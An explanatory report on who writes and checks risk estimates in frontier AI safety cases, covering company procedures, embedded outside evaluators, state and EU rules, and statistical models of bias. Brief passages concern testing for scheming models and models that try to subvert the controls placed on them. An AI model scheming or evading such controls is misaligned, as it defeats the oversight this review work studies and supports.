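# Independent review of risk estimates in AI safety cases

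## Safety cases, motivated optimism and independence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil installations write them to obtain a licence, and developers of the most capable AI models have begun to write them, or similar documents, before releasing their models. Each AI safety case contains at least one risk estimate, which may be a stated probability or level of harm, or a finding that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold. The people who produce these estimates usually work for the company that wants to release the model, and they stand to gain from its release through their shares and careers. Should a separate team that doesn't stand to gain check the estimates before release?

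Anthropic had to produce such an estimate in the late summer of 2026, before it released its model Claude Mythos 5.1. Its staff had to judge whether the model crossed the company's CB-2 threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. If the staff had concluded that Mythos 5.1 crossed it, they would also have had to argue that safeguards kept the risk low enough to justify release.

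Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports mixed evidence. Two chemistry experts found the model about as helpful as its predecessor and comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. In an exercise on a crop disease, five teams drew up plans with the model's help, and graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of teams with plant pathologists. But experts also saw weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only a specialist would catch. The company concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, and released the general-access version on 1 September with the same biological safeguards as the previous one.

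### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into a claim (which they call the objective), the arguments for it, the evidence behind the arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. They sketch a case for an imaginary chatbot open to anyone with a free online account:

- The claim is that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year.
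- The argument is that the system could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it has not crossed any of several capability "red lines".
- The evidence includes test results, a record of how experts chose the red lines, a report by outside specialists who attacked the system to find its faults, and a forecast of how much later improvements could add to its abilities.
- The scope allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt and equip the model, and for a limited amount of further training. Beyond that the developer must write a new case.

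The developer bears the burden of proof, so the system is considered unsafe until there is a convincing argument that it is safe. A safety case must explain why the test results are sufficient evidence of safety, so reassuring results alone are not enough. Critics have long complained that safety cases give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

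Typically, an author writes a safety case, a reviewer who did not produce its risk estimate checks it, and a decision-maker (senior management, the board or a regulator) acts on it. Companies divide this work differently. When Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a practice report for Anthropic on the risk that its models might act against their developers' intentions, two other named people wrote an internal review, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote an independent one.

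### Where judgement enters

An author first has to choose which threats to count. Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro concerns scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. Its first premise is that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. The second, based on tests, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If both premises are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

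*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) disputes the safety case's first premise. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, even though nobody had hidden anything. That was an accident, but a scheming model with the same privileged access could do the same damage with one accepted change. An author who started from the CrowdStrike failure would have written different tests.

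The wording of a threshold is also a choice. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In its risk report, Anthropic accepts that its models may give people trying to make such weapons significant uplift, but concludes that the models do not meet the new threshold. There can be good reasons for a change like this, since a threshold that every useful model meets is of little use for making decisions. But the company that changed the threshold also benefits when its models don't meet it.

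The author of a safety case must also decide how to interpret the results. With one chemistry expert at 0 and two far higher, an author could take the middle score, take the highest (reasoning that an attacker needs only one good session), or exclude the outlier. In June 2026 Anthropic called its CB-2 finding for the earlier Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that a later model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2 either, but asked in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) what higher score would have triggered the threshold. Unless authors set that score beforehand, they can decide what the results mean after seeing them.

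The last step, from results to a final estimate, often requires the largest inference. For example, to support the one-in-ten-million objective in the chatbot sketch from experience alone, at the usual 95% confidence, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event. No developer will have that record, so any estimate this low rests on reasoning about things nobody has observed.

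Even a threshold that looks like simple measurement leaves room for judgment. Anthropic has one for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Both rates and AI's role have to be estimated. On 1 September Anthropic reported no sustained doubling due to AI. In early November it warned in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study of the company, thought that Anthropic had already crossed it.

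### Four causes of a low estimate

A low risk estimate may be right. If it is too low, independent review can remedy some causes of the error but is nearly useless against others.

The author may underestimate risk through ignorance. Perhaps nobody ran the test that would have exposed a capability, or nobody thought of the threat. Leaving out a threat can only lower the total, so a series of estimates that are all too low does not by itself prove bias. A reviewer helps here by knowing more or testing more. Making the reviewer's pay independent of the launch does not add knowledge, and an outsider who sees less than the author may do worse.

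Ordinary overconfidence is too much trust in one's own judgement, regardless of what depends on the answer. A second opinion can help a little, but a reviewer with the same training and habits will probably be overconfident too, however independent. Feedback corrects overconfidence more directly. A look-back compares past forecasts with what later happened, and shows whether events that a forecaster gave a 10% chance happened about one time in ten. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

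Motivated optimism occurs when estimators underestimate a risk, or overestimate a value, because they stand to gain from the favourable answer. It does not require bad faith or even awareness. A person who hopes that a model is below the risk threshold may stop testing once the results look good, or check an alarming result three times but a reassuring one only once, and could defend each of these steps if asked. The distinguishing feature of motivated optimism is that the estimate depends on what the estimator stands to gain, so someone who gains from the opposite answer would reach a different estimate from the same evidence.

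The DeepMind reviewers name confirmation bias (the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes) and conflicted incentives as hazards when developers write their own cases. Confirmation bias could persist even if the pay came from someone else. Structural independence is meant to remove conflicted incentives by separating, by rule, a reviewer's pay, reporting line, appointment and career from the people who gain from the decision. The case's author still has the same stake, so how much the final risk estimate improves depends on whether the reviewer can see and undo the author's choices, a problem economists have studied with formal models.

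An author who deliberately misreports a risk estimate believes the risk is higher than the stated figure. A reviewer who has access to the raw results and nothing to lose by exposing the misreporting may catch it, and the prospect of being caught may deter it. But if the reviewer sees only what the author provides, they may be fooled, and their approval will then make the false figure somewhat more credible.

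It is rarely possible to tell from a single estimate which of these produced it. To isolate motivated optimism, a researcher has to change the estimator's stake while keeping the evidence the same, or collect many estimates with known outcomes and compare those made by people who stood to gain with those made by people who did not.

### Six features of independence

Reviewer independence has at least six features, and a reviewer can have some of them without the others.

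| Feature | Little independence | Much independence |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the reviewer | The team or company that wants the launch | A body that pays the same whatever the finding |
| Whom the reviewer reports to | The executive in charge of the launch | The board or a regulator |
| Who chooses the reviewer | The author, who can pick someone else next time | Someone with no stake in the launch, for a fixed term |
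| Where the reviewer's career leads | Into the teams under review | Into a separate profession or reviewing body |
| Whose number is used | The author's, with the reviewer's comments attached | The reviewer's, or the author's only once the reviewer accepts it |
| Who may publish | The company alone | The reviewer, without the company's consent |

A weakness in one feature of an independent review can undo the strength of another. A reviewer paid a flat fee still has a reason to please the company if they need it to choose them again next year. An employee whose bonus does not depend on the launch may own shares whose price does. And a reviewer with no stake in the outcome changes nothing if the decision-maker keeps using the author's risk estimate.

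The timing of a review can determine whether the developer's estimate or the reviewer's informs a decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered the company's models as of 15 July. Its estimate can inform Anthropic's next decision, but not those the company had made by July.

The right to publish can also vary greatly between reviews by the same reviewer for the same company, as METR's work for Anthropic shows. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or remove any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Readers know this because the review was published, and they might never have heard of one that Anthropic had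 vetoed.

A few weeks later, METR worked under different terms for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR freely stated its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competing developers. That reason may well be sound, but without the evidence outsiders cannot check METR's conclusions for themselves.

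### The three lines model

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes the Three Lines Model, a standard way for large companies to separate the people who take risks from the people who check them. The first line is the operating teams, which provide the product and have final responsibility for managing its risks. In an AI company, these would be the people who train and release models. The second line, the risk function, gives the first line expertise and also monitors and challenges it. The third line, internal audit, examines whether the company's risk management and controls work. It is independent of senior management and reports to the board of directors, usually through the board's audit committee. External auditors and regulators are outside the company and more independent still.

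Most listed companies use the model, especially banks and other financial firms. It has critics, and Schuett warns that senior management can capture an internal audit department. On the six features, internal audit is strong on the reporting line but weaker on pay, because the auditors are employees of the company they examine.

Internal auditors also have a different job, which is to assess whether the process for managing risk is adequate. A company could pass their audit while its leaders relied on an author's figure that nobody else had re-estimated. An assurance team, a standing group that checks other teams' estimates before a decision, does the second line's work of challenging those estimates. Whether to also separate it from management, like the third line, is a design choice.

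Three older professions offer evidence on that choice. Assurance teams in oil companies check geologists' estimates of how likely a prospect is to hold oil, and how much, before the company pays for a well. The drilling results can then be compared with the estimates. Credit rating analysts judge how likely a borrower is to default, usually while that borrower pays their agency (the issuer-pays arrangement), so their ratings can show what happens when the party under review chooses and pays the reviewer. Internal auditors examine their own employer's risk management. Companies differ in whom the chief auditor reports to and where the job leads, so researchers can compare different reporting lines and career paths.

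## Who writes, reviews and approves risk estimates at AI companies

At Anthropic, the executives who run the company have the final say on its risk estimates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. It commits the company to publishing a Risk Report, an assessment of the catastrophic risks of its models, every three to six months. Each report goes through four steps:

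1. Anthropic's own subject experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues comment on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff who carries out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment may go ahead.
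4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who elect some of its directors.

Anthropic's board and trust normally learn of the decision to go ahead after the executives have made it. They have to approve the report only when a major part of the reasoning for that decision is the argument that Anthropic's models add little marginal risk because other companies' models already pose the same danger.

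The authors may use their colleagues' comments to improve the report, but the policy does not require them to. Any objections they ignore still reach the executives, the board and the trust in writing. Nobody in the four steps is responsible for producing a second estimate from the same evidence, as an assurance team would be.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also propose changes to the policy, including its danger thresholds, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. So the same two people can propose moving a threshold and later judge whether a model has crossed it. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Under the revised wording, a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools made research far faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace of progress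 constant. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that progress at a constant pace may simply continue at that pace.

The policy has some checks on the executives. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Breach reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to at least one board member. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its risk estimates were sound.

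These four steps apply to Risk Reports. Anthropic often releases models between reports and publishes its findings about them in a system card, as it did with the CB-2 finding for Claude Mythos 5.1. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve such a release, but the policy does not require a round of comments on it.

### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that the company has concluded crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the trust can each decide that the redactions are that serious.

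The first condition is weak because it depends on the estimate that most needs checking. If the authors underestimate how much AI speeds up research, they will conclude that no model has crossed the threshold, and the company won't have to bring in a reviewer. This matters in practice because METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR could make this assessment because Anthropic has sought more reviews than its minimum requires. The condition also doesn't require a reviewer when a model crosses the threshold for novel weapons.

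A review is also compulsory if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, a power Anthropic gave it in April 2026. The Trust can request a review of all or part of a report, whatever the company has concluded about its models. This is a better safeguard against motivated optimism, since the trustees hold no shares in the company. It works only if the trustees know enough to tell when a review is needed, and much of what they know comes from Anthropic's briefings.

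The rules on who may review are stricter than the rules on when to review. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and anyone above them in the organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and those above them also may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at Anthropic. The company should avoid teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on working with it and similar companies. It must consult the board on its choice of reviewer and get the trust's approval.

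These bans do not cover friendship or shared offices. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not meaningfully independent, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the legal standard for accountants. These ties show only that METR might go easy on Anthropic, and whether it has done so must be judged from its findings.

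The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before an external reviewer receives it. The reviewer gets it within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to move towards finishing external review before the board and the trust finish theirs, and that it may later require this, though the executives would still approve the report first.

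### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff write reports on what a model can do and how well the safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group, a standing panel of OpenAI's own senior staff, reviews these reports and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

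OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is closer to an assurance team than anything in Anthropic's policy, because its regular job is to challenge other people's reports. But OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can overrule them. The Safety and Security Committee is more independent of the business. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, describes safety and security as the narrow area in which the nonprofit kept total control when OpenAI restructured.

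Google DeepMind also relies on internal committees. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Under the February 2025 version, Google may release a model that has reached such a level only after a corporate governance body finds the safety case adequate. The framework names several councils within Google DeepMind and Google that can review the company's response. In September 2025 the company extended safety case reviews to some large-scale internal uses of its models. Council members work for the company that wants to use the model, though they may work separately from the team that trained it.

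### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Until the autumn of 2026, outside reviewers worked mainly from what a company sent them. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version, a draft of its internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, received more for its review of the chapter on chemical and biological risks. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic gave SecureBio the unedited report and 110 pages of extra material, and answered more than 70 follow-up questions in two months. Anthropic kept the right to veto or redact SecureBio's review.

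A reviewer who depends on documents has to know what to ask for. In October 2026 Anthropic tried to remove this obstacle by bringing six METR employees into its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. The six have company hardware, desks and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

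Anthropic still withholds some information from the METR team, including customer data, privileged legal communications and the architecture of its models. It withholds the architecture on the grounds that evaluators also work with its competitors, and that a leak would do much damage while the information seldom bears on risk. It can make exceptions when the architecture is relevant to risk. METR's other staff are not allowed to see the team's work.

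According to 春夏冬, Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. On the lowest tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow question with whatever information Anthropic provides, and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. On the middle tier, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic may demand the removal of information in categories the contract defines, but the evaluator may say publicly whether the removals were justified. METR is on the highest tier, with similar publication rights and much deeper access.

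Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out, it decides whether a passage falls into one of the protected categories. METR's main defence is its right to tell readers what it could see and what it had to leave out. In its November assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss after Anthropic's removals, and said some removals were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

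Funding for evaluators is the least settled part of the arrangement. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. In the long run, it would like a pooled fund or a government to pay them, and it aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support such work. Neither source exists yet. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, which is the issuer-pays model, and is discussing with METR and other nonprofits whether they could fund part of a trial themselves. Losing one client would hardly hurt a company as large as Accenture, but it might hurt the team there that does the evaluations.

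OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments and terms differ. OpenAI had earlier described third-party testing as adding "protections against self-confirmation".

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, gives the fullest account of one agreement. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. They have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to the models' raw reasoning, selected tests, past test transcripts and safety case documents. Transluce states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant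 it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before anyone outside can see it. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, so the omission affects the public more than the people who oversee OpenAI.

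Apollo Research, which studies scheming, will have a team of six work inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

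Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues the agreements fall short of that pledge. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's assignment looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that hoped for such an offer would have a strong reason to please the company, however much it was paid for the evaluation.

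The table sets Anthropic's own procedure and the two best-documented evaluator agreements against the six features of independence.

| Feature | Anthropic's internal review | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays the reviewer | Anthropic | Under discussion; METR may pay for part of a trial | Not OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace |
| Whom the reviewer reports to | Anthropic's management | METR | Transluce; the Safety and Security Committee also gets the full findings |
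| Who chooses the reviewer | Anthropic | Anthropic; the trust must approve external reviewers of Risk Reports | OpenAI, which also approves each team member |
| Where the reviewer's career leads | No restriction in the policy | No restriction on later jobs in the policy | OpenAI lists cooling-off periods among its protocols |
| Whose number is used | The one that the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve | Anthropic's; METR can publish its own view | OpenAI's; Transluce can publish its own view |
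| Who may publish | Anthropic | METR, without approval but subject to redactions | Transluce, subject to redactions and only on released models |

Both outside evaluators are much more independent than the internal reviewers in whom they report to and what they can publish. Their advantage is much smaller in how reviewers are chosen and how their estimates are used. A month before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges objected that the company could withdraw any authority METR had over it. METR now has enforceable rights while its contract lasts, but Anthropic signed voluntarily and no law requires it to sign another.

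### Pay and shares

Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers from having a financial interest in the company. It has no rule on the pay or shares of the people who draft or approve the Risk Reports. The two approvers are the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Jared Kaplan, who became Responsible Scaling Officer in October 2024. Both are co-founders with large stakes in the company.

In the essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Such pledges reduce what a person gains privately from a higher share price, but they don't remove the motive to raise it, because donors would still like the causes they believe in to receive more.

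Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 changed the incentive in two ways. Staff can now see how the share price reacts to a launch or a delay on the same day. Once any restrictions on selling end, they can also sell soon after a release, perhaps long before anyone discovers that the risk estimate was wrong. While the company was private, they had to wait for its occasional share sales.

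Owning shares gives staff only a small financial incentive to be careful about rare catastrophes, even though a catastrophe would destroy the shares' value. Suppose an author holds $5 million in shares and a launch would raise their price by 2%, a gain of $100,000. If the launch also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless, the expected loss is $500. The author may care a great deal about the disaster for other reasons, but the gain on the shares is 200 times the expected loss.

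The listing also makes some shareholdings public, because US securities law requires directors and senior executives of listed companies to disclose their shares and report their trades within days. An ordinary researcher who drafts part of a Risk Report has no such duty.

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's pay in shares averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Altman, who has the final say under the framework, told the US Senate in 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI. Google DeepMind staff can receive shares in its parent, Alphabet. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so one model release probably affects the value of those shares less than it would at OpenAI.

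A company can also use equity to discourage criticism. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, refused to sign and expected to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after the report and said it would not take back anyone's vested equity. Anthropic's policy now rules out non-disparagement terms that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns.

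Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not publish whether launches affect the bonuses and promotions of the people who write their risk estimates, how many company shares these people hold, or how much of their wealth is in company stock. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much money these people would lose by delaying a release.

### Scores for the companies' frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the people who do so. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found in any of the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%.

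Companies may do more or less than their public documents describe, so a low score may partly reflect what a document left out. The scoring came out in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and introduced regular Risk Reports. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on the company's own reporting.

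### What the law requires

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes furthest towards asking for independent authors of risk estimates. The code is voluntary, but signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Commitment 8, which covers responsibility for systemic risk, signatories must make an executive responsible for supporting and monitoring risk management, and that executive may not also run core business activities such as research or product development. They must also assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to give the board or another independent body assurance that the risk processes are adequate.

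Under the same commitment, signatories agree to promote a healthy risk culture, for example by giving staff who assess risks suitable incentives and enough independence to encourage an unbiased assessment. This applies to authors as well as reviewers. But it is an example of good practice and doesn't limit shares or bonuses, so a company could sign the code and still pay its authors largely in stock. Under another part of the code, signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

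California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does not require whoever writes or reviews a risk assessment to be independent. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state to what extent third-party evaluators were involved. A developer may use no third-party evaluators, but it must disclose this.

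SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban can therefore apply to an author who deliberately misreports an estimate, but it will rarely apply to motivated optimism, because an overly optimistic author can still be acting in good faith. The law gives authors some protection from pressure, since a company may not retaliate against staff responsible for assessing critical safety risks who report a serious danger to the authorities.

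New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on published frameworks and incident reports. It lets developers choose the authors and reviewers, without requiring either to be independent.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. They require only the auditor to be independent, so employees who hold shares in the developer can still write its risk estimates.

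## Models of biased estimates and independent review

Simple models give a partial picture of how much harm an author's bias can do and how much of that harm a reviewer can undo. They also show how an estimate can come out too low even when nobody is biased.

### Bias near a threshold

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 2% has log-odds of −3.89, and a risk of 1% has log-odds of −4.60. Subtracting 1 on this scale divides the odds by about 2.7 wherever one starts, so the scale suits small risks, which people can easily misjudge by a factor of two or three. Suppose an author's estimates follow this rule:

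reported log-odds = true log-odds + random error − bias

The random error varies from one estimate to the next and averages zero, while the bias lowers every estimate by the same amount. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses nearly the same rule to describe hiring panels, peer reviewers and judges of AI models.

Suppose a company deploys a model if the reported risk is below 1%, and the true risk is 2%. Leaving random error aside, an author with a bias of 1 reports about 0.75%, so the company deploys the model. If the bias is halved, the reported risk rises to about 1.2%, and the company doesn't deploy it. A reform that removes only half of the bias can therefore reverse the decision.

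In other cases the same bias doesn't change whether the model passes. A model with a true risk of 10% still fails when the author reports 3.9%, and one with a true risk of 0.5% correctly passes. A bias of 1 wrongly passes only models with a true risk between 1% and about 2.7%, and a bias of 0.5 narrows that range to between 1% and 1.6%. Removing bias therefore matters most for models near the threshold.

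Random error makes these boundaries less sharp. If the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, a model with a true risk of 2% passes 8% of the time when the author is unbiased, 34% when the author has a bias of 0.5, and 72% when the bias is 1.

If the decision-maker knew that the bias was 1, a reviewer would be unnecessary. The company could keep the biased author and require a reported risk below 0.37% instead of 1%. But measuring a bias requires past estimates with known outcomes, and almost none exist for catastrophes. An author who found out about the stricter threshold might also understate the risk even more in the next estimate.

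### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company is considering ten versions of a release, each with different safeguards, and all ten have a true risk of 2%. Staff estimate each risk without bias, with a standard error of 0.5 in log-odds, and the company picks the version with the lowest estimate. On average, that estimate is 0.77 below the truth in log-odds, a reported risk of about 0.94%. The lowest of ten estimates falls below the 1% threshold 56% of the time, compared with 8% for a single estimate.

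In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The paper gave this effect its name. With three equally good options, the best estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average.

The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values differ substantially, because the option with the highest estimate is then often the best one. It weakens more slowly than the original paper reported, because a simulation error had made the effect look too small. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values are separated by one standard error. The disappointment nearly disappears at a separation of three standard errors.

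The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the choice may be sensible and only the estimate of its value too optimistic. But in a safety case, the company uses the estimate both to choose a version and to decide whether to release any of them. Suppose the true risks of the ten versions vary around 2% with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds. The version with the lowest estimate then has a reported risk of about 0.68% and a true risk of about 1.2%. That version was a good choice among the ten, but the company should not have released it.

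An author can also select on error with a single model by trying several analyses and keeping the most reassuring result. For example, there were several defensible ways to combine the three chemistry experts' scores for Claude Mythos 5.1, and an author could have tried them all before choosing one. The effect would be smaller than with ten separate estimates, because analyses of the same data share much of their error.

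Published benchmark scores can carry the same error. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates the market for AI evaluations and includes selection to imitate how results reach the public. In the simulation, a developer's published score on a benchmark is the highest the developer has obtained so far, so noise can raise the score but never lower it.

Structural independence does not remove this error, because a reviewer with no stake who picks the lowest of ten estimates gets the same 0.94%. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected of a typical option, moving noisier estimates further. If the ten versions are known to be equally risky, the best estimate for the chosen one is the average of all ten, about 2%, and the release fails. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which compares corrections for randomised experiments, warns that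 no single method suits every purpose, partly because a method that removes bias can add variance. To make such a correction, a reviewer must also know how many versions or analyses the author tried, but a safety case may present only the one chosen.

### Bias and knowledge

An author who gains from a launch may still know far more about the model than an outsider. One way to weigh bias against knowledge is to compare expected squared error, which is the square of the bias plus the square of the standard error. An author with a bias of 1 and a standard error of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 1.25. An outsider with a bias of 0.2 and a standard error of 1 does slightly better, at 1.04.

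The outsider loses the lead once limited access pushes their standard error above 1.1, and at 1.2 they score 1.48. Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, and seeing only a model's inputs and outputs is not enough for many rigorous audits. So by limiting access, a company can make a reviewer less accurate than its own staff, even if the reviewer remains independent. If better access cut the outsider's standard error to 0.7, their score would improve to 0.53.

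Squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. A company deciding whether to release a model can make two different mistakes, so the table also shows how often each estimator, with the 1% threshold, would pass a model with a true risk of 2% and how often it would block one with a true risk of 0.5%.

| Estimator | Bias | Standard error | Squared error | Passes a 2% risk | Blocks a 0.5% risk |
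|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 72% | Under 0.1% |
| Author with half the bias | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 34% | 1% |
| Outsider with good access | 0.2 | 1 | 1.04 | 31% | 18% |
| Outsider with limited access | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.48 | 34% | 23% |
| Average of author and well-informed outsider | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 43% | 1% |

The outsider with limited access has the largest squared error but passes the dangerous model less than half as often as the author does. However, this outsider also blocks nearly a quarter of the safe models, which would give a company some reason to complain. If releasing a dangerous model is much worse than needlessly delaying a safe one, the outsider may still be the better judge.

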